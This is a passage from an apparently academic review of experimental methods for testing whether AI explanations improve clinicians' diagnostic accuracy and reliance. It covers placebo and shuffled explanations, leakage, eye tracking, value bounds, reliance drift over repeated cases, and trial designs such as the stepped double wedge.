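Reweighting changes how much each kind of case counts, but it can't correct for how the experiment affected clinicians' behavior. If frequent errors made participants suspicious of the AI, their caution still affects the estimates, whatever value of *p* the researchers use. The wrong predictions in the experiment also have to resemble those in practice. How clinicians respond to errors planted in easy cases is weak evidence of how they would respond to an AI that fails mainly on hard ones.

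A single error rate is also often too coarse, because missed diseases and false alarms differ in frequency and consequences. Suppose that 8 in 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the software misses one of them and wrongly marks 50 healthy women. An explanation helps radiologists clear 10 percentage points more of the wrongly marked women, but they catch 10 points fewer of the cancers that the software missed. In an experiment with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, these changes would cancel out in the overall error rate. In the programme, the explanation would raise accuracy slightly and prevent 50 unnecessary recalls for every additional cancer missed. Whether that exchange is acceptable is a clinical judgement, so researchers need to report the two effects separately.

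## Testing whether the content of the explanation matters

A difference between clinicians who see an explanation and those who don't may come from the explanation's presence rather than its content. If radiologists follow an AI more often when a paragraph accompanies its diagnosis, they may have compared the paragraph with the scan, or they may have assumed the explanation was sound because the software gave one. Digital Health Insights suggests, in its account of the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, that the very existence of explanations may be overly persuasive. Those experiments couldn't test this idea because every explanation in them had real content.

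### Showing the explanation without the prediction

Researchers can withhold the AI's diagnosis so that a radiologist can't copy it. They can then show her only a heatmap or some similar past cases, and check whether she does better than she does unaided.

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, studied 16 orthopaedists who looked for vertebral fractures on 18 X-rays. Each doctor first gave a diagnosis. The software did not classify the patient's X-ray, but retrieved three similar ones with known diagnoses, two that agreed with the doctor's answer and one that contradicted it. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis.

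Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not significant. The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. They can't have made any of the 11 corrections by copying a prediction, so these are better evidence of reasoning than the corrections in most human-first studies. But some doctors might have made the same corrections by looking again, and no group took a second look without the similar cases. The retrieved cases favoured the doctor's first answer by two to one, which may be why so few doctors changed their minds. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did, although the residents rated the similar cases as more useful.

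Researchers can also delay the prediction instead of removing it, as Rainey and colleagues did when they showed radiographers a heatmap before the AI's diagnosis.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hiding the prediction achieves little if the explanation reveals it, a problem known as leakage. A heatmap with one bright patch over the heart suggests that the AI found something wrong there, and a heatmap with no bright patches suggests that it found nothing wrong. If the software retrieves four past cases and all four are pneumonia, any doctor can infer the prediction.

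Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested explanation by example on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four formats. One format, two-factor retrieval, showed the AI's diagnosis with four X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of it. It is called two-factor because the software has to find suitable examples and the physician has to see that they resemble the patient's X-ray. The AI was right in two-thirds of the cases.

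| What physicians saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that two-factor retrieval outperformed the other formats, but the evidence of any benefit is weak. Its advantage over the diagnosis alone was 5 points where the AI was right and zero where it was wrong, and each figure's 95% confidence interval extends at least 12 points either way. The researchers also infer that physicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong. However, physicians without AI were right on only 24% of those X-rays, so incorrect AI advice could have overturned few correct answers.

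The diagnosis was on the screen along with the examples, so the experiment can't isolate the examples' effect. Hiding the diagnosis would not have solved this, because all four examples carried the predicted label and would still have revealed it. Cabitza and colleagues avoided the problem by always showing cases with both labels.

Researchers can measure leakage by asking a separate group to guess the AI's prediction from the explanation alone. If two diagnoses are equally common, guessing correctly 50% of the time is no better than chance, so nothing has leaked. If people guess correctly 95% of the time, a clinician in the main experiment could copy the implied answer almost as easily as a stated one. Some leakage is unavoidable because a good explanation of a cancer prediction should point to signs of cancer.

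### Radiologists who opened the heatmap first

In the mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists each assigned BI-RADS categories to both breasts on 15 mammograms. Separate buttons revealed the AI's suggestion and the heatmap, so the radiologists could choose the order, and the researchers logged every click. A control group had no heatmap. Some of the other radiologists could also open a chart that showed how much attributes such as the patient's age and the shape of a mass had supposedly influenced the suggestion.

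Radiologists opened the heatmap before the suggestion in 52% of readings and after it in only 9%. The 52% seems to include control-group readings, so the share among radiologists who had a heatmap was probably about 60%. Many of them may have used the heatmap to direct their own search rather than to check a suggestion they had already read.

The groups with and without explanations did not differ significantly in diagnostic error. Across the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong.

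The heatmaps also showed radiologists much of an answer, even if they opened nothing else, because red meant a high probability of malignant tissue, yellow a low probability and green none. A senior radiologist, rather than a model, drew them by marking the areas most likely to be abnormal, so they contained an expert's opinion of the image. Real software might have produced less helpful heatmaps.

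### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but contains nothing the reader can use. An example would be "The model predicted pneumonia because its analysis of the image indicated pneumonia." With a placebo group, researchers can divide the explanation effect into two parts:

explanation effect = (accuracy with placebo − accuracy with prediction only) + (accuracy with real explanation − accuracy with placebo)

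The first difference is the effect of having any explanation at all, and the second is the effect of its content.

The idea of a placebo explanation, a reason that contains no information, comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. An example is asking to jump the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make copies." According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), Langer's team found that people accept such reasons when the inconvenience is small, and examine the content of a reason only when something prompts them to. The paper also describes two later experiments with software. Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations made a system for recommending healthy choices seem more trustworthy, just as real ones did. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier more when given placebo explanations than when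 given none.

Shymanski and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the age at which someone should start claiming a Social Security pension to receive the most money over a lifetime. They practised on ten problems and saw the best answer after each. One-third also saw an explanation based on how the payments work, one-third saw a placebo explanation that added no new information, and the rest saw no explanation. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help.

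People who had seen real explanations made smaller errors on the test than people who had seen placebos (p = 0.0025). The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations (p = 0.47). Participants rated the real and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. However, the experiment tested learning rather than reliance, because the explanations came after each practice answer and the test had no AI suggestions to copy.

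*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides evidence on copying by reanalysing an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 10).

By the formula above, the presence of highlighting accounts for 7 of the 10 points and its content for the other 3, which may be due to chance. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so the 7-point gain most likely arose because highlighting of any kind made people follow the AI more often, though it may also have made them read more carefully. Without the random heatmaps, researchers could have attributed all 10 points to the content.

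People don't always accept empty explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* reports a 2019 experiment outside medicine in which participants received predictions from classifiers of different accuracy. With a classifier that was 76% accurate, their behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful to the model and the most mistrust when they were random. With a classifier that was only 3% accurate, the explanations made no difference.

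### Shuffled explanations

Researchers can also pair each patient's case with an explanation that the software produced for a different patient. Shuffling explanations this way preserves their colours, length and vocabulary but removes their connection to the case. Researchers have to swap written rationales only between patients with the same predicted diagnosis, because an argument for heart failure next to a prediction of pneumonia would look like a software fault.

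A shuffled explanation, such as a heatmap from another patient, may do harm by drawing attention to healthy tissue and away from a tumour. If clinicians do better with real heatmaps than with shuffled ones, the real ones helped, the shuffled ones did harm, or both. Adding a group that sees only the prediction can separate these effects. Suppose accuracy is 80% with real heatmaps, 74% with shuffled ones and 79% with the prediction alone. Then the shuffled heatmaps lowered accuracy by 5 points, and the real ones raised it by only 1 point.

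Any substitute should also match the format of the real explanation, so a one-line placebo would be a poor comparison for a detailed paragraph. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared two methods of calculating how much each patient characteristic contributed to a prediction. Medical students and members of the public at first seemed to trust one method more. When the researchers took format into account, participants trusted that method more only when its written version was compared with the other method's chart, which suggests that they mainly preferred text.

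These placebo and random-explanation experiments did not test clinicians making diagnoses, and clinicians may be better than lay people at noticing that a medical explanation is empty. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports a closer clinical test. In one of its two experiments, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant. The researchers found that explanations could have no effect or a harmful one. This was not a placebo test, however, because an incorrect explanation can mislead a reader in a way that an empty one can't.

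### Gaze, clicks and time

Researchers can also record what clinicians do with an explanation instead of changing it. In a 2024 study, Nagendran and colleagues had 19 intensive care doctors treat a mannequin in a simulated ward while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose drug doses. A screen by the bed then showed an AI recommendation and four explanations at once, and the doctor could revise the doses. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were dangerous overdoses or underdoses.

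The doctors' eyes paused on the AI screen (a "fixation") an average of 962 times in an unsafe case and 704 times in a safe one. Each of the four explanations received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, which the researchers do not consider an appreciable difference. Together, the explanations account for 76 of the 258 additional fixations, or nearly 30%, yet the researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. They acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference in attention to the explanations, so the study is weak evidence that doctors neglect explanations when a recommendation alarms them.

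For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so different explanations can't be why the doctors responded differently to safe and unsafe advice. However, a real system's explanations would usually change with its recommendations, and the experiment can't show whether doctors would have noticed a bad explanation. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a larger experiment combining safe and unsafe advice with good, poor or no explanations.

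Doctors can look at an explanation without using it. One of the four explanations described the past patients who had most influenced the AI. It received 6.1 times as much gaze as expected from its size on the screen, the highest ratio of the four, but the doctors rated it the least useful. It was one of the wordier explanations, so they may have looked at it longer because it took longer to read.

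They may also have been puzzled by it. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, participants talked through their reasoning as they used a tool that predicted whether lung cancer would return. Seven of the ten said that the similar patients shown as an explanation had confused or misled them. An eye tracker would have recorded their confusion as attention. However, having to think aloud can change how a doctor approaches the case.

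A brief look at an explanation does not prove that a clinician neglected it, because an expert may need only a glance to judge whether an outlined feature is there. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that more experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. Among those who wore a dedicated eye tracker, the correlation between experience and fixations was −0.78 with the AI's prediction alone and −0.61 with explanations.

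In that study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed images of eight melanomas and eight harmless moles with the AI's prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the prediction and an explanation that named and outlined the relevant features. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

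The gain of 2.8 points was larger than the nonsignificant gain in the team's 2024 melanoma study. Chanda and colleagues point out that the newer AI was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, which was more likely to be correct. But the phase with explanations again came last and used the same images in the same order, so some of the gain may come from reading the images again.

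Greater compliance with the AI may also account for some of the 2.8-point gain. In the cases with gaze data, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If the AI was as accurate on these images as on its full test set (86.5%), this increase in agreement would produce about 1.4 points of the gain even if the dermatologists agreed more often regardless of whether the AI was right.

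The gaze data can't show whether the content of the explanation matters. Shown only the AI's prediction, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7, but the screen also had more to look at. The difference between agreement and disagreement is also ambiguous, because looking harder could be either a cause or a result of disagreeing. The researchers note that eye tracking can't measure why someone looked at something.

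Decision time is just as ambiguous. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. When the professionals agreed with the AI, they took 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 seconds without one. As in the retinopathy study, faster decisions could mean less checking or quicker checking. The cases with explanations also came second and involved different patients, so practice or easier cases could explain the ten-second difference.

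These measures are better at showing that clinicians didn't use an explanation than that they did. In the mammography pilot, radiologists who could open the chart of attributes did so for more than two seconds in only 9% of readings, so its content can't have influenced many of their decisions. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also found that radiologists who consulted the chart more often were more accurate. That doesn't show that the chart helped, because careful radiologists may both open it more often and make fewer mistakes.

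### The most an explanation could add

If an explanation has no effect, clinicians may have ignored useful content, or the explanation may have contained nothing useful. Guo and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much improvement is possible. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each condition occurs with each pattern of information and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let *R* be this decision-maker's average score with a given set of information.

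The obvious test is to compare *R* with and without the explanation. But if the ideal decision-maker already has the image and the prediction, the explanation never adds anything:

*R*(image, prediction, explanation) = *R*(image, prediction)

The software produces the explanation from the image and the prediction, so the explanation can't add any information about the patient. When the software also derives its prediction from the image alone, the ideal decision-maker doesn't need the prediction either, and both sides equal *R*(image). Explanations can help real clinicians only because they don't extract all the information in an image themselves.

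The researchers therefore use three other comparisons:

theoretic value = *R*(image) − *R*(no information about the patient)

human-complementary value = *R*(image) − *R*(clinicians' decisions without the explanation)

behavioural value = clinicians' actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual patients. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that clinicians' decisions don't yet capture. When clinicians see the prediction in both conditions, the behavioural value is the explanation effect.

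Suppose that 40 of 100 breast lumps are cancers and that each correct diagnosis scores one point. Without any information about the patients, the best policy is to call every lump benign, which is right 60 times. If the images contain enough information for the ideal decision-maker to get 90 right, the theoretic value is 90 − 60 = 30 points per 100 patients.

With the prediction alone, radiologists call 40 lumps cancer and are right about 30, and call 60 benign and are right about 50, so they are right 80 times out of 100. Someone who saw only their decisions could do no better than adopt them, so the human-complementary value is 90 − 80 = 10 points. An explanation that raised the radiologists' score to 84 would have a behavioural value of 4 points, or 40% of the available improvement. If they had started at 89, even the best possible explanation could have added only 1 point because of the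 ceiling effect.

This bound can fail when clinicians make a consistent error. For example, if most of the radiologists' cancer calls were wrong, the ideal decision-maker would overrule those calls and score higher than the radiologists did. An explanation that corrected the error could then improve the radiologists' score by more than the human-complementary value. The improvement still cannot exceed *R*(image) minus the radiologists' actual score.

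Guo and colleagues applied the method to a biopsy decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and not doing a biopsy scored 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without information about the patient. They then tested four kinds of explanation, including LIME and the most similar past case. None alone added much to the human decisions, which they had inferred from radiology reports by a fixed rule. An explanation would therefore have to help mainly by getting doctors to see more in the X-ray.

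*R*(image) is difficult to estimate. Every X-ray is unique, so a computer could memorise the diagnosis for each one and appear perfect. To prevent this, the researchers sort the images into groups and check the result on images they set aside, so the bound depends partly on how they group the images. Doctors may also know things the image doesn't show, such as how the patient looked during an examination, and could then exceed a bound based on the image alone.

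Researchers can still use the bound to identify experiments that are unlikely to succeed. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. Adding explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. But a gain within the bound is not evidence that people used the content, since the random highlights on the hotel reviews contained no useful information and still raised accuracy by 7 points.

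## How reliance changes over repeated cases

The measured effect of an explanation also depends on when clinicians see it, because how often they copy the software's predictions changes over time. They may copy more often after a run of correct predictions and start checking again after a visible error.

Suppose radiologists read 40 cases with an AI's predictions, and the share of predictions they copy rises evenly from 50% on the first case to 90% on the last. They copy about 60% in the first 20 cases and about 80% in the last 20. If the researchers show heatmaps only in the last 20, the heatmaps appear to raise copying by about 20 percentage points, although they had no effect.

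The extra copying would also raise accuracy where the AI is right and lower it where the AI is wrong, as a persuasive explanation would. Showing half of the radiologists the heatmaps first instead cancels out the drift only if copying changes in the same way in both halves. It may not, because seeing heatmaps early may affect how copying changes over later cases.

### How a track record changes reliance

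*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change outside medicine. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed reasoning questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer when it differed from their own.

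| Model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Each percentage comes from only about 20 students, so the rise from 80% to 95% represents about three more students. Jones and colleagues conclude from four experiments that reliance tended to start high and fall after errors rather than build up after successes. If clinicians behave similarly, falling reliance after visible errors may distort experiments more than growing trust does.

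The order in which people see an AI's errors affects their reliance on it less in some tasks than in others. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw correct AI output first relied on it too much, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. In Pesenti and colleagues' own first experiment, 359 people checked boxes that a fictitious model had drawn around blurred faces. The model was right on 60% of images for everyone, but its errors came mostly early for some participants and mostly late for others. On difficult images with a wrong box, participants' own boxes overlapped with the model's by 19% when errors came early and by 24% when they came late. The two groups' trust ratings were almost identical. These participants were correcting explanations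 rather than using them to make decisions, so the small effect may not apply to diagnosis.

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues asked people to estimate prison terms in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with AI advice. People relied more on an accurate model than on an inaccurate one, and their reliance did not decline over the 20 cases. Everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations changed the trend.

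### Four effects over time

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) offers a way to measure how reliance changes over repeated cases. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials in which some participants used an algorithm more than once, including 149 trials in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the algorithm was removed. An AI tool screened the papers and one person checked its entries, so the count may be slightly off.

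The framework defines four effects, each comparing clinicians' accuracy on the same case under two histories of AI assistance. Let *A*(before, now) be their average accuracy on that case, where "before" is whether they had AI assistance on all earlier cases and "now" is whether they have it on this one.

global effect = *A*(AI, AI) − *A*(none, none)

immediate effect = *A*(none, AI) − *A*(none, none)

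habituation effect = *A*(AI, AI) − *A*(none, AI)

skilling effect = *A*(AI, none) − *A*(none, none)

The global effect compares constant assistance with none at all. It is the sum of the immediate effect, which is the effect of assistance on a clinician using it for the first time, and the habituation effect, which is the difference earlier use makes to a clinician who still has assistance. The skilling effect is the difference earlier use makes to a clinician who no longer has assistance. A negative skilling effect means that she performs worse than if she had never had it.

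Wang and Baiocchi wrote these definitions for AI assistance as a whole, not for explanations. But the same formulas work for explanations if every clinician sees the prediction on every case and only the explanation varies. In this invented example, all the clinicians have seen predictions since the first case:

| Explanations on cases 1–39 | Explanation on case 40 | Accuracy on case 40 |
|---|---|---|
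| No | No | 79% |
| No | Yes | 84% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% |
| Yes | No | 78% |

The immediate effect is 5 points, the habituation effect −3, the global effect 2 and the skilling effect −1. Perhaps clinicians read their first explanation closely and only skim the later ones. A study that introduced explanations just before case 40 would report a benefit of 5 points, more than twice the 2 points that clinicians gain after using them all along.

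A negative habituation effect may occur because clinicians have come to accept any prediction that has an explanation beside it, or because they have stopped reading the explanations. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which. Researchers can also separately analyze the cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians who accept any prediction with an explanation will follow wrong predictions more often than the prediction-only group does, whereas clinicians who ignore explanations will follow wrong predictions about as often as that group.

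Reliance on the predictions themselves also changes during the session, even among clinicians who never see an explanation. An explanation that first appears on case 40 may therefore reach people who copy far more than they did on case 1. The framework can separate this from habituation:

change in global effect since the first case = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

If clinicians copy the AI's diagnosis more often by case 40, and explanations therefore influence them less, the immediate effect shrinks. Any difference that comes from growing used to explanations appears in the habituation effect.

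### The stepped double wedge design

To estimate all four effects, researchers need clinicians with different histories at the same point in the session. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start a treatment at staggered times. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge, which adds groups that stop at staggered times, one group that always has the treatment and one that never does. For explanations, a 40-case session in four blocks might look like this, where P means the prediction only and E means the prediction with an explanation:

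| Group | Cases 1–10 | Cases 11–20 | Cases 21–30 | Cases 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | E | E | E | E |
| Never | P | P | P | P |
| Starts at case 11 | P | E | E | E |
| Starts at case 21 | P | P | E | E |
| Starts at case 31 | P | P | P | E |
| Stops at case 11 | E | P | P | P |
| Stops at case 21 | E | E | P | P |
| Stops at case 31 | E | E | E | P |

In the last block, the global effect is the difference between "always" and "never". Comparing "starts at case 31" with "never" gives the immediate effect, now averaged over ten cases, and comparing "always" with "starts at case 31" gives the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference between "stops at case 31" and "never". All the groups have seen 30 predictions by then, so growing familiarity with them affects every group and is not mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

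However, each comparison uses few people. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers, which would be about 11 per group here. Researchers who want only the global effect get a more precise estimate by assigning every clinician to "always" or "never".

### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Researchers can also decide at random, for each case, whether a clinician gets assistance, as they did in 52 of the 274 trials. This design is efficient because each clinician serves as her own comparison, but it assumes that assistance on one case does not affect the next.

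*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) questions the assumption that a decision-maker's response to advice in one case is unaffected by the other cases she sees. It discusses a trial in which a Wisconsin judge saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. People like to apply one policy consistently, so a judge who sees the score half the time may decide to ignore it, which she might not do if she always saw it. In one of the paper's models, the chance that a decision-maker follows the advice rises with the share of earlier cases in which she saw any. In another, it falls with the share of earlier cases in which she saw the advice turn out wrong.

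Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error when automation bias grows with use. Let *m* be the share of cases with AI assistance, *p* the AI's accuracy, and *g* the extra agreement with the AI that would eventually build up if clinicians had assistance on every case. In a long trial with yes-or-no decisions:

bias in the estimated global effect = −(1 − *m*) × (2*p* − 1) × *g*

Suppose clinicians have assistance on half the cases, the AI is right 80% of the time, and constant use would raise agreement by 20 points. In the trial, agreement rises by only 10 points because clinicians see the AI half as often. The estimated gain in accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 = 6 points too small. On cases where the AI is wrong, constant use would also lower clinicians' accuracy by 10 points more than the trial estimate. If clinicians instead grow tired of the AI's mistakes and follow it less, the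 trial estimate of its overall benefit is too high.

The same problem can arise when researchers randomise explanations. Gaube and colleagues added arrows to a random half of each physician's X-rays. With only eight cases per person, habits had little time to form. In a longer study, a physician might start checking the areas that arrows usually mark, even on X-rays without arrows, and the measured effect of the arrows would shrink.

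Case-by-case randomisation can still be the better choice in a small trial. In simulations of growing automation bias, Wang and Baiocchi compared its total error with that of the stepped double wedge, counting both bias and random noise. When constant use raised agreement by 20 points, the stepped double wedge had the smaller error only with more than about 175 decision-makers. The threshold was about 833 for a rise of 10 points and 3,678 for a rise of 5. Most trials are much smaller than that. But without further assumptions about how people adapt, researchers can't use case-by-case randomisation to estimate the immediate, habituation or skilling effects.

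### Carry-over in crossover studies

In a crossover study, carry-over is any effect of the earlier condition that persists into the later one, such as what clinicians have learned from explanations about where the software fails. For example, accuracy could rise from 79% to 85% with explanations, then fall only to 83% when they are removed.

| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, then explanations | 79% | 85% |
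| Explanations, then prediction only | 85% | 83% |

Average accuracy is 85% with explanations and 81% without, which makes the explanation effect look like 4 points instead of 6. Although the researchers balanced the order, half of the 4-point carry-over is subtracted from the estimate. Using only the first period gives the right answer, but it discards half the data and no longer compares each clinician with herself. A crossover also needs a group that never sees explanations to separate what clinicians learn from explanations from what they learn through ordinary practice.

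In drug trials, researchers can base the length of a washout on how quickly the body clears the drug, according to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*. Researchers have no similar guide to how long knowledge lasts. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which covers studies of clinicians working with machine learning, found 12 studies with crossover designs, with washouts ranging from 2–6 hours to two months. Participants may remember difficult cases for a long time, but their diagnostic criteria may change during a long washout. Even after a long break, they may still remember what the explanations taught them about the software.

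### Stated accuracy and feedback

Reliance depends on both the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they observe, according to research cited by Raji and Liu. If researchers announce that the software is 95% accurate and then plant errors in 30% of cases, clinicians who notice the errors will probably begin the session too trusting and end it suspicious. An average over the whole session would describe neither state, so researchers should also report reliance for the early and late cases separately. In contrast, Dratsch and colleagues showed ten correct suggestions before the first error to build trust.

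Clinicians can learn from errors only if they find out about them. When Jones and colleagues gave students feedback, the students came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and a model's record made no reliable difference to how often they followed it. In a clinic, feedback is often late and incomplete. A radiologist may learn within weeks that a biopsy found no cancer, but a tumour that she and the software both missed may not be found for years. An experiment that reveals the answer after every case could therefore make clinicians look better at judging the software than they would be in practice.

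Explanations might partly replace feedback if they expose errors as they happen. Their effect may also depend on how much the clinician trusts the software at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations timed to moments when lay people and doctors had low or high trust, and reports less inappropriate reliance. So the same explanation could help a sceptical newcomer but do little for a colleague who already trusts the software.

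### From one session to months of use

In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28. If an AI is right on 95% of cases, 28 cases contain one or two errors on average, and about a quarter of clinicians would see none. Someone who uses the same software for 1,000 cases would see about 50 errors. One session can show how clinicians react to unfamiliar software, but gives them little chance to learn the software's weaknesses.

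Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that with continued use they learn which findings the AI often gets wrong, so they recheck those and move faster through the rest. One also said that people become more accepting over time. Both could be true, but interviews can't establish whether the radiologists accept the correct predictions.

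*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) followed eight readers of chest X-rays, four at each of two British hospital trusts, through ten sessions over three months. In each session, the readers accepted or rejected commercial AI software's output on 18 X-rays. Agreement with the software stayed flat at one trust. At the other, the fitted trend implies a rise from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth (p = 0.020).

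According to the abstract, this rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but the study had no reference standard, so the readers may instead have learned that the software was usually right. The rise was also uneven, with one reader at that site agreeing more over time and another less. Neither crossed the limits the researchers had set for a real change in behaviour. The readers whose agreement rose were senior trainees who fitted the task around clinical duties, while those at the other site were experienced radiographers with dedicated time. Workload could therefore explain the difference just as well as experience.

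Studies of explanations over longer use are rarer still. In *X-ToM* (2019), an early experiment outside medicine, eight people's reliance on a system that gave explanations increased significantly only after several sessions. That part of the study had no comparison without explanations, so the increase could have come from familiarity with the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The three clinicians who tested the software came to trust it when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. But the test included only nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so the study does not measure reliance.

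A hospital could run a stepped double wedge by storing a schedule for each clinician that turns explanations on or off. But clinicians talk to each other. If a radiologist with heatmaps tells her colleagues that the software reacts to surgical clips, the prediction-only group learns it too, and the measured effect shrinks. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole groups or sites when this is likely. Eight schedules would then require at least eight departments, and separating the effect of explanations from differences between departments would require more than one department per schedule.
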